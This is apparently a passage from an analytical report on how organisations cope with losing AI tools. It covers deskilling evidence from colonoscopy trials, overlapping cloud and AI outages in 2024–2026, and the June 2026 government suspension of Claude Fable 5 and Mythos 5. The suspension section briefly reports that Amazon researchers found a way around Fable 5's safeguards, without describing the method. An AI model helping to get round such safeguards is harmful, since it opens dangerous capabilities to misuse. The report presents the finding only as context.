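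Some of the study's other figures are also reasons for caution. Doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, no better than their unaided rate before it was introduced. A general loss of attention could explain that, but so could patients having fewer adenomas. The largest fall, 12.1 percentage points, was at the clinic that had started with the highest rate, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that unusually high rates tend to move back toward the average by chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

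### Later studies from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that recorded 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The researchers measured the share of examinations that found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimeters or more. Among the seven less experienced doctors, this rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after removal. Among the six experienced doctors, it was 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before AI.

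The trial is weaker evidence against deskilling than it first appears. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of roughly five points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. They also found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning during the trial, which lasted years, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer examinations after losing the software.

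Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention might fade once the software is permanently removed. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a Japanese study, makes this explanation less convincing. Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one center for three years, during which only half of the examination rooms had the software. These doctors also moved between working with AI and without it, but their unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who had started with high rates improved.

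Three years is long enough for doctors to improve for other reasons, and the Japanese researchers did not assign patients at random. In *Reply to Henry and East*, published in February 2026, they write that the studies of deskilling differ too much in their periods, populations and methods to support definite conclusions. In December 2025, Budzyń and colleagues replied to letters about their own paper, calling the work "hypothesis-generating" and asking for trials to establish whether the effect was real. It is plausible that AI deskills experienced doctors, but nobody has demonstrated it yet.

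In one of those letters, which has the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) question whether a decline in one skill is always a problem. They argue that people who hand part of a job to a reliable tool may pay more attention to the rest of it. They call this skill reallocation and consider it unsafe only when an institution fails to preserve the abilities it would need without the tool.

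### From individuals to organizations

None of these studies measures how an organization copes with losing AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments mostly test students and novices, while workplace data mostly cover skilled staff and don't record what anyone is learning. There is little evidence of how a department of experienced people would perform if it lost an assistant it had used for two years, and the experiments provide no evidence of how its managers would respond.

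Unlike a person working alone on three fraction problems, a manager can give the difficult work to whoever has kept the skill. Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three had lower detection rates after the software was removed and three had higher rates, though with so few doctors much of that may be chance. An office that knew which staff still worked well unaided could lose less than the average suggests.

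Checklists can make up for some of what people forget, such as which documents a claim needs. Bainbridge warned against relying on them too much, because written procedures can't cover every situation and someone has to fill the gaps, so checklists should help more with routine claims than with disputed ones.

Retraining depends on how quickly skills return, and the experiments provide very little evidence on that. The imaginary claims office closes 250 claims a day without its assistant. If its staff had lost 8% of their unaided output, about the relative fall in the second fraction experiment, they would close 230. If the assistant were then unavailable for ten working days, clearing the backlog would take 42.5 working days instead of 37.5. If staff recovered their old speed after two days, it would take 38.5. Liu and colleagues stopped after three problems, so their results can't distinguish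 between these cases.

An organization can also do worse than the experiments suggest. Participants began each unaided problem from the start, whereas staff may inherit claims that an agent has left half-finished. Bainbridge noted that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Staff taking over from an agent would need similar time to catch up.

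An office can measure some of this itself. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measuring performance separately with and without it. Bainbridge made a similar proposal in 1983, suggesting that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that isn't possible, practice on a simulator. Such sessions keep skills in use and show how many claims staff can close without AI.

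A single session can't show whether that number is falling. In the Polish clinics, the detection rate was 28.4% before AI was introduced. Afterward, over the same months, it was 25.3% with AI and 22.4% without it. Without the earlier figure, that difference looks like a gain from the software. An office needs a measurement from before it adopts an assistant, or at least a series of measurements on similar claims, to tell whether such a gap reflects a useful tool or a decline in its staff.

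## Cloud outages and the overlapping AI failures of September 2026

A second assistant is usually a quicker fallback than staff working unaided, unless the same problem has stopped both. Three large computing failures in 2024 and 2025 disabled services that customers had thought were separate. Three of the leading AI assistants failed at the same time on the morning of September 3, 2026.

### Three faults that spread

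CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows so it can inspect everything else on the machine. On July 19, 2024, it sent customers a faulty data file. According to the company's root cause analysis, the file caused the software to check a 21st input when the software had only 20. The software read past the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. This protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but many of the others kept crashing at startup before they could download the correction. Technicians had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers were affected.

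In a 2025 paper in *JAMA Network Open*, Tully and colleagues measured the effect on US hospitals by scanning their computer services that were reachable from the internet. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care. The researchers could tell from the scans that a service had stopped responding, but not whether any patient was harmed.

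Hosted AI models are easier to repair than those Windows machines because the faulty software runs on the provider's computers, so one fix restores service for every customer. But a single fault can also cut off all of them, along with the customers of other companies that rely on the provider.

In June 2025, Google Cloud copied a policy update with blank fields to all its regions within seconds, as Tauschek (2026) describes in *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap*. The blanks triggered a defect in the layer that checks requests to Google's services, and many of those services returned errors for about three hours. Cloudflare, a separate company that delivers and protects websites, kept its main network online, but one of its data stores relied on outside storage that failed with Google Cloud. Several Cloudflare products that read from that data store were impaired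 for two hours and 28 minutes, including Access, which controls who can log in to a company's systems, and Workers AI, which runs AI models. A business that used Google for computing and Cloudflare for logins could therefore lose both to the same failure, despite having separate contracts.

The Amazon Web Services (AWS) outage of October 2025 began when a fault in an automated update left the domain name system (DNS) entry for its DynamoDB database empty in one region. Programs use DNS to look up a service's numerical address, so they could no longer find the database. The fault was a race condition, which depends on which of two processes finishes first. Other AWS services needed DynamoDB, so the outage also disrupted starting new servers, distributing traffic and checking identities. Backlogs kept some of these services unstable after the database returned, and the disruption lasted more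 than 14 hours in total. It affected ChatGPT, Slack and Snapchat.

Customers can limit this kind of damage. In 2017, an AWS operator mistyped a value and removed too many servers from the S3 storage service, which took more than four hours to recover. Tauschek notes that Netflix stayed up because it had designed its systems to tolerate the loss of components. AWS was less well prepared, since the console for managing its public status page depended on S3.

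### The morning of September 3

Outages at single AI providers are common, but *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to go down together. Grok is made by Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Times in the table are US Eastern.

| Service | Trouble began | Trouble ended | Cause given by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | About 9:25 a.m. | 12:16 p.m. | An infrastructure issue |
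| Grok | 9:30 a.m. | About 1:07 p.m. | An outage at its Memphis computing site |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 10:43 a.m. | Fix at about 11:17 a.m.; incident closed at 12:55 p.m. | A routing error |
| Gemini (not confirmed by Google) | About 10:45 a.m. | About 11:15 a.m. | None |

The incident affected Claude's website, coding tool and application programming interface (API), which other companies' programs use to send requests to the model. Anthropic said it had found the cause within about 15 minutes, according to the status updates copied in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), but the repair took much longer. By 11:25 a.m., only Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 were still failing, so an office that used Fable 5.1 could resume work nearly an hour before Anthropic's stated end of the incident.

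OpenAI told WIRED that a routing error had made ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, unavailable for some users. The fault began at 10:43, but OpenAI did not post a public notice until 10:58, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). For those 15 minutes, customers whose requests were failing could not tell from the status page whether OpenAI was at fault. OpenAI also warned that people who controlled Codex remotely might have to pair their phones with it again.

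Ticong (2026), in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*, compared the companies' published records and found that the three confirmed outages overlapped for 93 minutes, from 10:43, when OpenAI's fault began, to 12:16, when Anthropic's ended. This figure is best read as an upper limit, because OpenAI dates its fix to about 11:17. If the fix ended OpenAI's outage, all three services were failing together for only 34 minutes.

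User complaints fit the shorter figure better. Downdetector, where users report faults, had more than 37,000 reports about ChatGPT at around 11 a.m. and fewer than 1,500 by noon, according to Rigsby's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Hit by Widespread AI Outages*. However, Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) mentions a second period of errors at OpenAI later, so some users probably had trouble for longer. The published times don't show what share of requests failed, and some people could still use each service even at the worst point.

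### Whether the outages had a common cause

SpaceXAI apologized to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners," which it didn't name. Anthropic was an obvious candidate because in May 2026 it had agreed to rent capacity at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) put the amount at more than 300 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) states that Anthropic took all of the site's computing capacity.

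Anthropic was one of SpaceX's compute partners, but nobody has established that it was one of the "impacted" ones. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) noted that Anthropic had not said whether its problems were related to the data center, and the company declined to comment to WIRED.

The two companies reported trouble within about seven minutes of each other, which suggests a connection. But if Anthropic was using the whole of Colossus 1, a fault confined to that site should not have stopped Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX has other data centers and had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to them. The "Memphis compute center" in the apology may have been a different site, or the fault may have been in power or network equipment that several sites share. Anthropic also rents computing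 from other companies, so losing Memphis would not necessarily have taken down Claude, although losing a large block of capacity could easily overload the rest. A shared fault in Memphis could plausibly explain both the Claude and Grok outages, but this remains unproven.

The case for including ChatGPT is weaker because OpenAI gave a separate cause and its problems started more than an hour after the others. Reporters looked for a failure at a company that all three relied on. Rigsby mentions problems at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, during the same period, but WIRED and Tauschek found no outage at Azure, AWS or Cloudflare that could explain the morning's failures. None of the three AI companies has publicly linked its outage to another's.

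One outage can cause another even when the services share no equipment. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* relays a suggestion from users on X that people who lost Claude and Grok moved to ChatGPT and overwhelmed it. The unconfirmed trouble at Gemini began at almost the same time as ChatGPT's, which is consistent with displaced users moving to both. However, an hour and a quarter is a long time for a surge to take effect, and OpenAI blamed routing. Both explanations could be true, because a routing error does more damage when traffic is heavy, but no company has published the traffic figures needed to test whether a surge contributed.

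### How a backup becomes overloaded

Something similar may have happened in June 2024, when Claude and the AI search service Perplexity failed on the same morning as ChatGPT. Tech Newsday's *AI meltdown* (2024) reports that a surge in requests put Perplexity over capacity, though the companies did not confirm that the outages were connected.

The mechanism itself is well understood, and automatic retries make it worse. Imagine two providers that can each answer 100 requests a second and normally receive 70. One fails, and half its customers switch automatically to the other, which now receives 105. If nobody retried, it would turn away 5 requests a second. But suppose that each customer's program makes up to five attempts. The rejected requests come back on top of the new ones, the share of attempts that fail goes up, and that produces more retries. Let p be the chance that an attempt fails.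 Since a request is lost only if all five attempts fail, the load settles where

105 × (1 − p⁵) = 100,

which gives p of about 0.54. The provider then receives about 219 attempts a second in order to answer 100. An overload of 5% has turned into more than twice the traffic that the provider can handle. This calculation also assumes that turning a request away costs nothing. In reality each rejection uses some computing, so the provider would answer fewer than 100.

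The remedy for an hour-long overload is a circuit breaker. Longer waits between retries don't help much, because the same number of retries eventually arrives.

On February 3, 2026, a configuration change at OpenAI caused errors in ChatGPT conversations and logins. OpenAI (2026) reports that extra traffic from retries increased the load on other systems and slowed recovery in one region. Most regions were working again after 51 minutes, but full recovery took almost three hours. Retries also raised traffic during a fault on February 12, but OpenAI restored normal service within 20 minutes.

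Automatic failover can fall short even within one company. According to OpenAI's account of an outage on July 19, 2026, maintenance took one regional copy of a database offline, and the remaining capacity in that region was too small for the full load. Requests slowed down or failed. The failures made caches, which store recent results so that the database isn't queried again, less effective, and this increased the load on other services. The automatic system moved too little traffic to other regions. After 38 minutes, engineers began moving traffic by hand, and service was back 19 minutes later.

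Four days later, a protective system made an outage longer. One of OpenAI's infrastructure suppliers mistakenly removed network routes during maintenance, which cut off traffic to and from one region. Service had begun to recover by late morning when the supplier's automatic defenses against floods of malicious traffic started dropping packets in other regions. OpenAI had to ask the supplier to lift those defenses. The incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes, and the disruption in the other regions accounted for much of the last three hours.

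Customers' programs rely partly on error codes to decide whether to retry a request, and those codes can be wrong. On June 2, 2026, a faulty configuration used up capacity in a system that ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's API all relied on. According to OpenAI, Codex rejected requests with code 429, which normally means that the customer has sent too many. A correctly written program would have waited and tried again, although the customer had done nothing wrong and the fault was not going to clear in a few seconds. The incident affected all three products, so a programmer who switched from Codex to ChatGPT might have found it failing too.

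### Why agents lose more than chats

An agent that fails can leave changes half made. It may lose minutes of work, as Tauschek points out, whereas a failed chat loses one answer. Longer jobs are also more likely to be running when an outage begins.

Suppose an office starts 1,000 jobs spread evenly over an eight-hour day. If each is a chat request that takes 20 seconds, on average fewer than one is running at any moment, so an outage interrupts almost nothing. If each is an agent task that takes 30 minutes, about 62 are running at any moment. These are on average half finished, so the office loses up to 15 or 16 hours of agent work when the provider fails, not counting the work it can't start during the outage.

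How much of that is lost depends on whether the agents saved their progress somewhere other than with the provider. An agent that records a checkpoint after each step can resume from the last one. Without checkpoints, restarting from the beginning can do more damage than the outage did, since the agent might pay a driver's claim twice. Engineers avoid this by making operations idempotent, meaning that repeating one has no further effect. For example, the payment system can give each claim a unique number and refuse a second payment under that number.

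Switching to another provider in the middle of a task is harder than switching between tasks. The new model needs the files, the record of earlier steps and permission to use the same tools, and it may interpret a half-finished plan differently. An office could reasonably send new work to the second provider and leave interrupted tasks until the first one returns, unless they are urgent.

### How much a second provider helps

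The value of a second provider depends mostly on how often the two fail together. Two providers might each be down 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time (1% of 1%), or about 0.9 hours a year, so the second provider removes 99% of the downtime.

Now suppose that a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from faults they share, such as a failure at a common cloud company. Then

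both down ≈ bq + ((1 − b)q)²,

where q is the share of time that each provider is down and b is the fraction of that downtime due to shared faults. The first term is the shared downtime, 0.1%. The second is the chance overlap of the faults that each provider has on its own, 0.9% of 0.9%, or about 0.008%. The total is 0.108%, or about 9.5 hours a year, more than ten times the figure for independent providers. The tenth is only an assumption, but almost any realistic number would make the first term the larger one.

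Adding a third provider that is exposed to the same shared faults would reduce the 9.5 hours only to about 8.8. Keeping two providers but halving their shared faults would reduce it to about 5.2. A business with two providers therefore gains more from choosing ones that run on different infrastructure than from adding a third. The calculation leaves out cases where one provider's failure overloads the other and brings it down too. These cases add to the time both are down, even if the providers share no equipment.

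One percent downtime is about right for some products and too pessimistic for others. OpenAI's status page has shown uptime of 99.26% for ChatGPT and 99.97% for its APIs. The ChatGPT figure is lower than the figure for any single part of the product, which suggests that it counts time when any part was impaired. If two APIs were each down 0.03% of the time and failed independently, their outages would overlap for about three seconds a year. If a tenth of that downtime were shared, the overlap would be about 16 minutes a year. As providers become more reliable, more of the remaining risk of simultaneous failure comes from what they have in common.

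The same arithmetic gives a rough idea of whether the September 3 overlap could have been chance. Three independent providers, each down 1% of the time, would all be down together for about 32 seconds in an average year, so 93 minutes in one morning would be an extraordinary coincidence. But if one fault in Memphis stopped both Claude and Grok, only that fault and ChatGPT's outage had to coincide. Two independent providers would both be down for about 53 minutes in an average year, so an occasional overlap of an hour or so would be unremarkable. In that case, chance could explain the timing of ChatGPT's outage. The calculation doesn't show that Claude and Grok shared a fault, and it assumes outages are equally likely at every hour, although demand and engineering work both peak on weekdays.

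### Counting bad days

The network-testing company Ookla has tried to count AI disruptions using Downdetector reports. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) summarizes its analysis of 3.7 million reports by US users between January 2025 and mid-April 2026. Ookla counted a disruption day whenever a service received more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Across Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, it found six such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude had 39 of the 51, Gemini seven, Copilot three and ChatGPT two.

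The 39 days out of 90 include any day with a fault, however short, so they don't mean Claude was down for 39 days. Users also report whatever they experience, which may be a failed login, a usage limit or a fault at a cloud company. The AWS failure of October 2025 alone produced more than 315,000 US reports.

Growth in a service's user base also raises its count of disruptions. Suppose a service typically received 10 reports a day over most of the period, so that more than 100 counts as a disruption. If its users then increase tenfold and complain at the same rate, an ordinary day brings 100 reports and any slightly worse day counts as a disruption. Claude's case is similar. It had almost no reports in early 2025 and a steady flow only from that July, so its median may reflect a much smaller service, depending on which months Ookla used to calculate it. ChatGPT was already huge in 2025. Its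 monthly median was 1,166 reports a day in April 2026, and ten times that is a very high threshold.

User growth probably doesn't explain the whole increase. Reports about Claude nearly tripled between February and March 2026, likely faster than its user base grew, and Ookla found that the bad days clustered around surges in demand and releases of new models. ChatGPT's median fell by almost half in a year while its use increased, which is fairly good evidence that it became more reliable. A business choosing a provider can learn more from the trend within one service than from a comparison between services.

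Counts also depend on which company collects the reports. On September 3, when Downdetector received its 37,000 reports about ChatGPT, the monitoring company Pulsetic recorded a peak of 11 reports an hour for ChatGPT and 185 for Claude. Pulsetic's figures alone would suggest that Claude had by far the larger outage.

OpenAI had another serious outage on September 25. According to NoCrash's *OpenAI major outage on September 25, 2026* (2026), it lasted 56 minutes and began just before 7 p.m. Eastern, when many American offices had closed. The status updates in Prismix's *Issues with Codex* (2026) describe a failure of Codex. About 20 minutes in, OpenAI told users that they could log in with an API key, a code that identifies a customer's account. Programmers who had a key and saw the update could start work again more than half an hour before everyone else.

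## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, three months before the overlapping outages, Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were working normally, because the US government had ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using them. The government made the decision to end the suspension, but Anthropic changed its safeguards in the meantime, which probably helped. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability, therefore slightly overstates the case when it describes the suspension as a legally required withdrawal "that the provider cannot fix".

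Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public with safeguards that redirect some requests about cybersecurity and biology to an older model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive cybersecurity.

### From release to shutdown

Times in the table are US Eastern.

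| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| June 11, evening | Amazon contacts the government about the models' safeguards |
| June 12, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down (according to an Anthropic source) |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control directive |
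| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | The government allows listed US organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The government withdraws the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that sells Anthropic's models through a cloud service, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon and at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

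The administration and Anthropic disagree about how much chance the company had to act before the order. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the administration set the 90-minute deadline in a 1 p.m. call but gave no details of the threat. The directive, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived almost three hours after that deadline.

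Anthropic then took less than five hours to remove the models. It was Friday night in New York and 3 a.m. on Saturday in London, so most offices had a weekend to find a substitute, though this helped little for anyone who had left an agent running overnight.

### Why everyone lost access

The letter required a license before any transfer of the models to another country or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times (2026). It also covered "deemed exports", a term in US export rules for giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States. Transferring the models to a French engineer in Chicago therefore required a license.

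OpenAI could comply with Italy's 2023 ban by blocking Italian internet addresses, because that order concerned people in Italy. An internet address shows a user's rough location but not their citizenship. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the US order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that many customers share the same cloud service, which made selective enforcement impractical.

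Business customers would have made such checks especially hard. When the imaginary claims office's software sends a form to a model, the request identifies the office's account but not the handler who will read the answer. Anthropic would have had to check its own users and trust every business customer to check its own staff. According to the letter, failing to comply could bring criminal and civil penalties, so a partial attempt would have been risky. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work.

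Two weeks later, the government adopted a more workable rule. Its letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), listed approved organizations and let their foreign employees, as well as Anthropic's, use Mythos 5 without a license. A provider can check which organization holds an account far more easily than the citizenship of everyone who uses it. But a list suits a restricted product like Mythos 5 better than Fable 5, which was on general sale.

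### The dispute over the order

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. A senior official also blamed the company's behavior, arguing in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that Anthropic did not take the request to fix the problem seriously enough. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix or pause the model.

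A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained only the demand to remove Fable 5 within 90 minutes. A person close to the company said Anthropic had also tested the model with the government before release and received approval to deploy it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It asks for the law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and argues that this order did not meet that standard.

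The disagreement about the danger is harder to settle. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the results in Amazon's report. If that is right, removing Fable 5 took very little away from attackers. But the Fox Business report describes a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and an administration official told Axios that rival models did not reach Mythos's level.

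Some outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response went well beyond what the report justified. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. The signatories know the subject well, but some had an interest in the outcome. At least one worked for Nvidia, which had access to Mythos through Glasswing. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government had not published its order, so most other people had to judge with less information.

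The order's procedure and legal basis were also in doubt. In July, the head of the export-control bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Export-control experts told Reuters that the regulations do not control remote use, which is how customers use AI models, and questioned whether the Commerce Department had the authority to act. These doubts did not help customers on June 12, because Anthropic obeyed the order the same evening. A firm planning for such an event has to assume that a provider will comply with an order before contesting it.

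### What customers lost

GitHub is the clearest named example. On June 12 it suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot, its coding assistant, while Opus 4.8 and the other Claude models stayed available. GitHub (2026) had left Fable 5 off by default for business customers. Administrators who turned it on had to accept that Anthropic would keep prompts and outputs for up to 30 days, which it did not do for its other models on Copilot. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had removed Fable 5 from the model menu in its own staff's version of Copilot before the government intervened, because this retention conflicted with its data rules.

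Some customers had begun to use Fable 5 for real work. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that automated jobs froze partway through and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones, but it doesn't name the companies. The Next Web reports that developers who were still evaluating Fable 5 for production went back to GPT-5.5 or an older Opus model. They lost their tests and access to a better model, but they had not yet rebuilt a product around it.

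The loss could have been larger for a firm with an unusually big project. Axios describes an early test in which the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to rework 50 million lines of code in one day, a job that would have taken its engineers over two months without the model. A company that had scheduled a similar project for mid-June would have had to postpone it or try it with a weaker model.

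The best usage data come from OpenRouter, a service that lets programmers reach many companies' models through one connection. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026) compares how much text customers sent to each model there each week.

| Week | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| June 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
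| June 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points after the week in which Fable 5 was released and went offline. According to the analysis, most of this went to GLM, the model family from the Chinese company Z.ai. However, the daily figures suggest that a product launch mattered more than the suspension. In the three days after Fable 5 went offline, GLM's traffic was between 36 billion and 50 billion tokens a day, below its earlier average of about 63 billion. It reached 262 billion on June 16, the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.2. Two of the three earlier days fell on a weekend, which may have lowered traffic, and people who had lost Fable 5 may have been more willing to try the new model.

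Anthropic's own traffic was still about a fifth higher in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5's release. This suggests that many customers stayed with Anthropic and used its older models, although the data don't track individual customers. OpenRouter's users can switch to another company's models unusually easily, so other businesses would probably have moved less.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in June, largely because of the government's limits on Fable 5, and later recovered, according to *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users*, an August Financial Times article. Yet even after Fable 5 returned, it did not become the main model for most business customers. Willison cites July billing data from the payment-card company Ramp showing that Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of spending on Anthropic's models, followed by Sonnet 4.6 with 8.3% and then Fable 5.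 Willison attributes this partly to Fable 5's high price, so the data don't directly measure how many firms the suspension put off.

Security teams lost Mythos 5, the model Anthropic had built for their work. The open letter argued that the order made it harder to find and repair software flaws. Some teams had a near substitute, though. heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos* reports that companies in Glasswing kept a preview version older than Mythos 5, and names the network company Cisco and the security firm Dragos. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had been using some version of Mythos through the program in early June. There appears to be no public record of an attack that succeeded, or a flaw that went unrepaired, because Mythos 5 was unavailable.

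Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the June 26 approval restored Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. On June 30, after the government had withdrawn the controls, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend access to the program's other American and foreign members.

Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* judged that the immediate effect on organizations was limited because Fable 5 had been live for only three days. It advised companies to decide task by task which work could go to another model and which should stop, rather than accept whatever substitute Anthropic's system chose automatically, because a substitute might be less accurate or use tools differently. It warned that people might have to take over tasks that needed the abilities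 of the newest models.

### Governments abroad

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, told reporters on June 16 that the suspension was "not necessarily a major issue" at that stage because Japan was still setting up an environment for testing Mythos. Katayama was more worried that releasing the models worldwide, even for three days, might have increased the risk of attacks. According to the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Japan had not yet received a precise official explanation from the United States.

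Britain asked for an exemption, but a source close to President Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The article says British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost a tool they had built into their work, but names none of them. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) attributes a similar claim about hospitals to one member of Parliament, Al Carns. Some British staff had no doubt tried Fable 5, but a hospital is unlikely to have made a three-day-old model part of patient care.

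*US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports the European Commission's objection that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission then discussed access with the White House, since Anthropic had no power to restore it. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among the organizations that lost access. But it also reports that Anthropic had been in talks to give ENISA access only days earlier, so the agency had probably been offered access but not yet received it.

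Several European politicians called the order proof that Washington had a "kill switch" for American AI. A commentary from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, disputes this because Americans lost the models too. It argues that the government probably targeted foreign nationals because export control was the only legal tool it immediately had. That is a reasonable explanation of the June 12 order, but the partial restoration of access on June 26 did favor American organizations. Even if nobody meant to cut Europe off, European governments could do little to regain access except lobby Washington.

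### What changed on return

Lutnick announced on June 30 that neither model needed a license any longer, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new filter that Anthropic had trained while working with the government. By Anthropic's figures, the filter blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the method that Amazon reported. It also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Users see a notice when this happens, and Opus 4.8 answers instead.

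Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests the filter would catch. Even a small share could matter to an agent, because one task can involve dozens of requests. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the filter wrongly flags 2% of requests and that each request is independent. The chance that it interrupts a 50-step task at least once is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Opus 4.8 would then handle at least one step in almost two-thirds of such tasks. It may do so well, but a firm that had tested a task entirely on Fable 5 in June would need to retest it.

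Access also became more limited for subscribers. Anthropic had originally included Fable 5 in several paid plans until June 22 at no extra cost. When the model returned, subscribers could use at most half of their weekly usage allowance on it, and Anthropic planned to charge separately for it after July 7, later postponed to July 12. Customers who bought the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore it, and Anthropic initially gave them no date.

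Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most capable models so that officials could test them before release. It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. The scale could make orders like this one easier to foresee, but only if the government uses it. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick had reserved the right to change the license requirements if circumstances changed.

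### How much the case tests resilience

Customers lost access less than five hours after the letter, and an order about a hosted model they had used for two years could take effect just as fast. The effect of losing such a model is much harder to predict from this case, because hardly anyone had had time to rewrite procedures around Fable 5 or lose skills by relying on it.

The older Claude models remained available, which also made a large difference. Suppose the imaginary claims office had moved to Fable 5 on the day it came out and was closing 440 claims a day, with 400 new ones arriving. If it could close 420 a day with Opus 4.8, no backlog would have formed. If the order had covered every Claude model and left the staff to close 250 a day by hand, the 12 weekdays without Fable 5 would have produced a backlog of 1,800 claims. Once Fable 5 returned, the office would have needed 45 working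 days to clear it.

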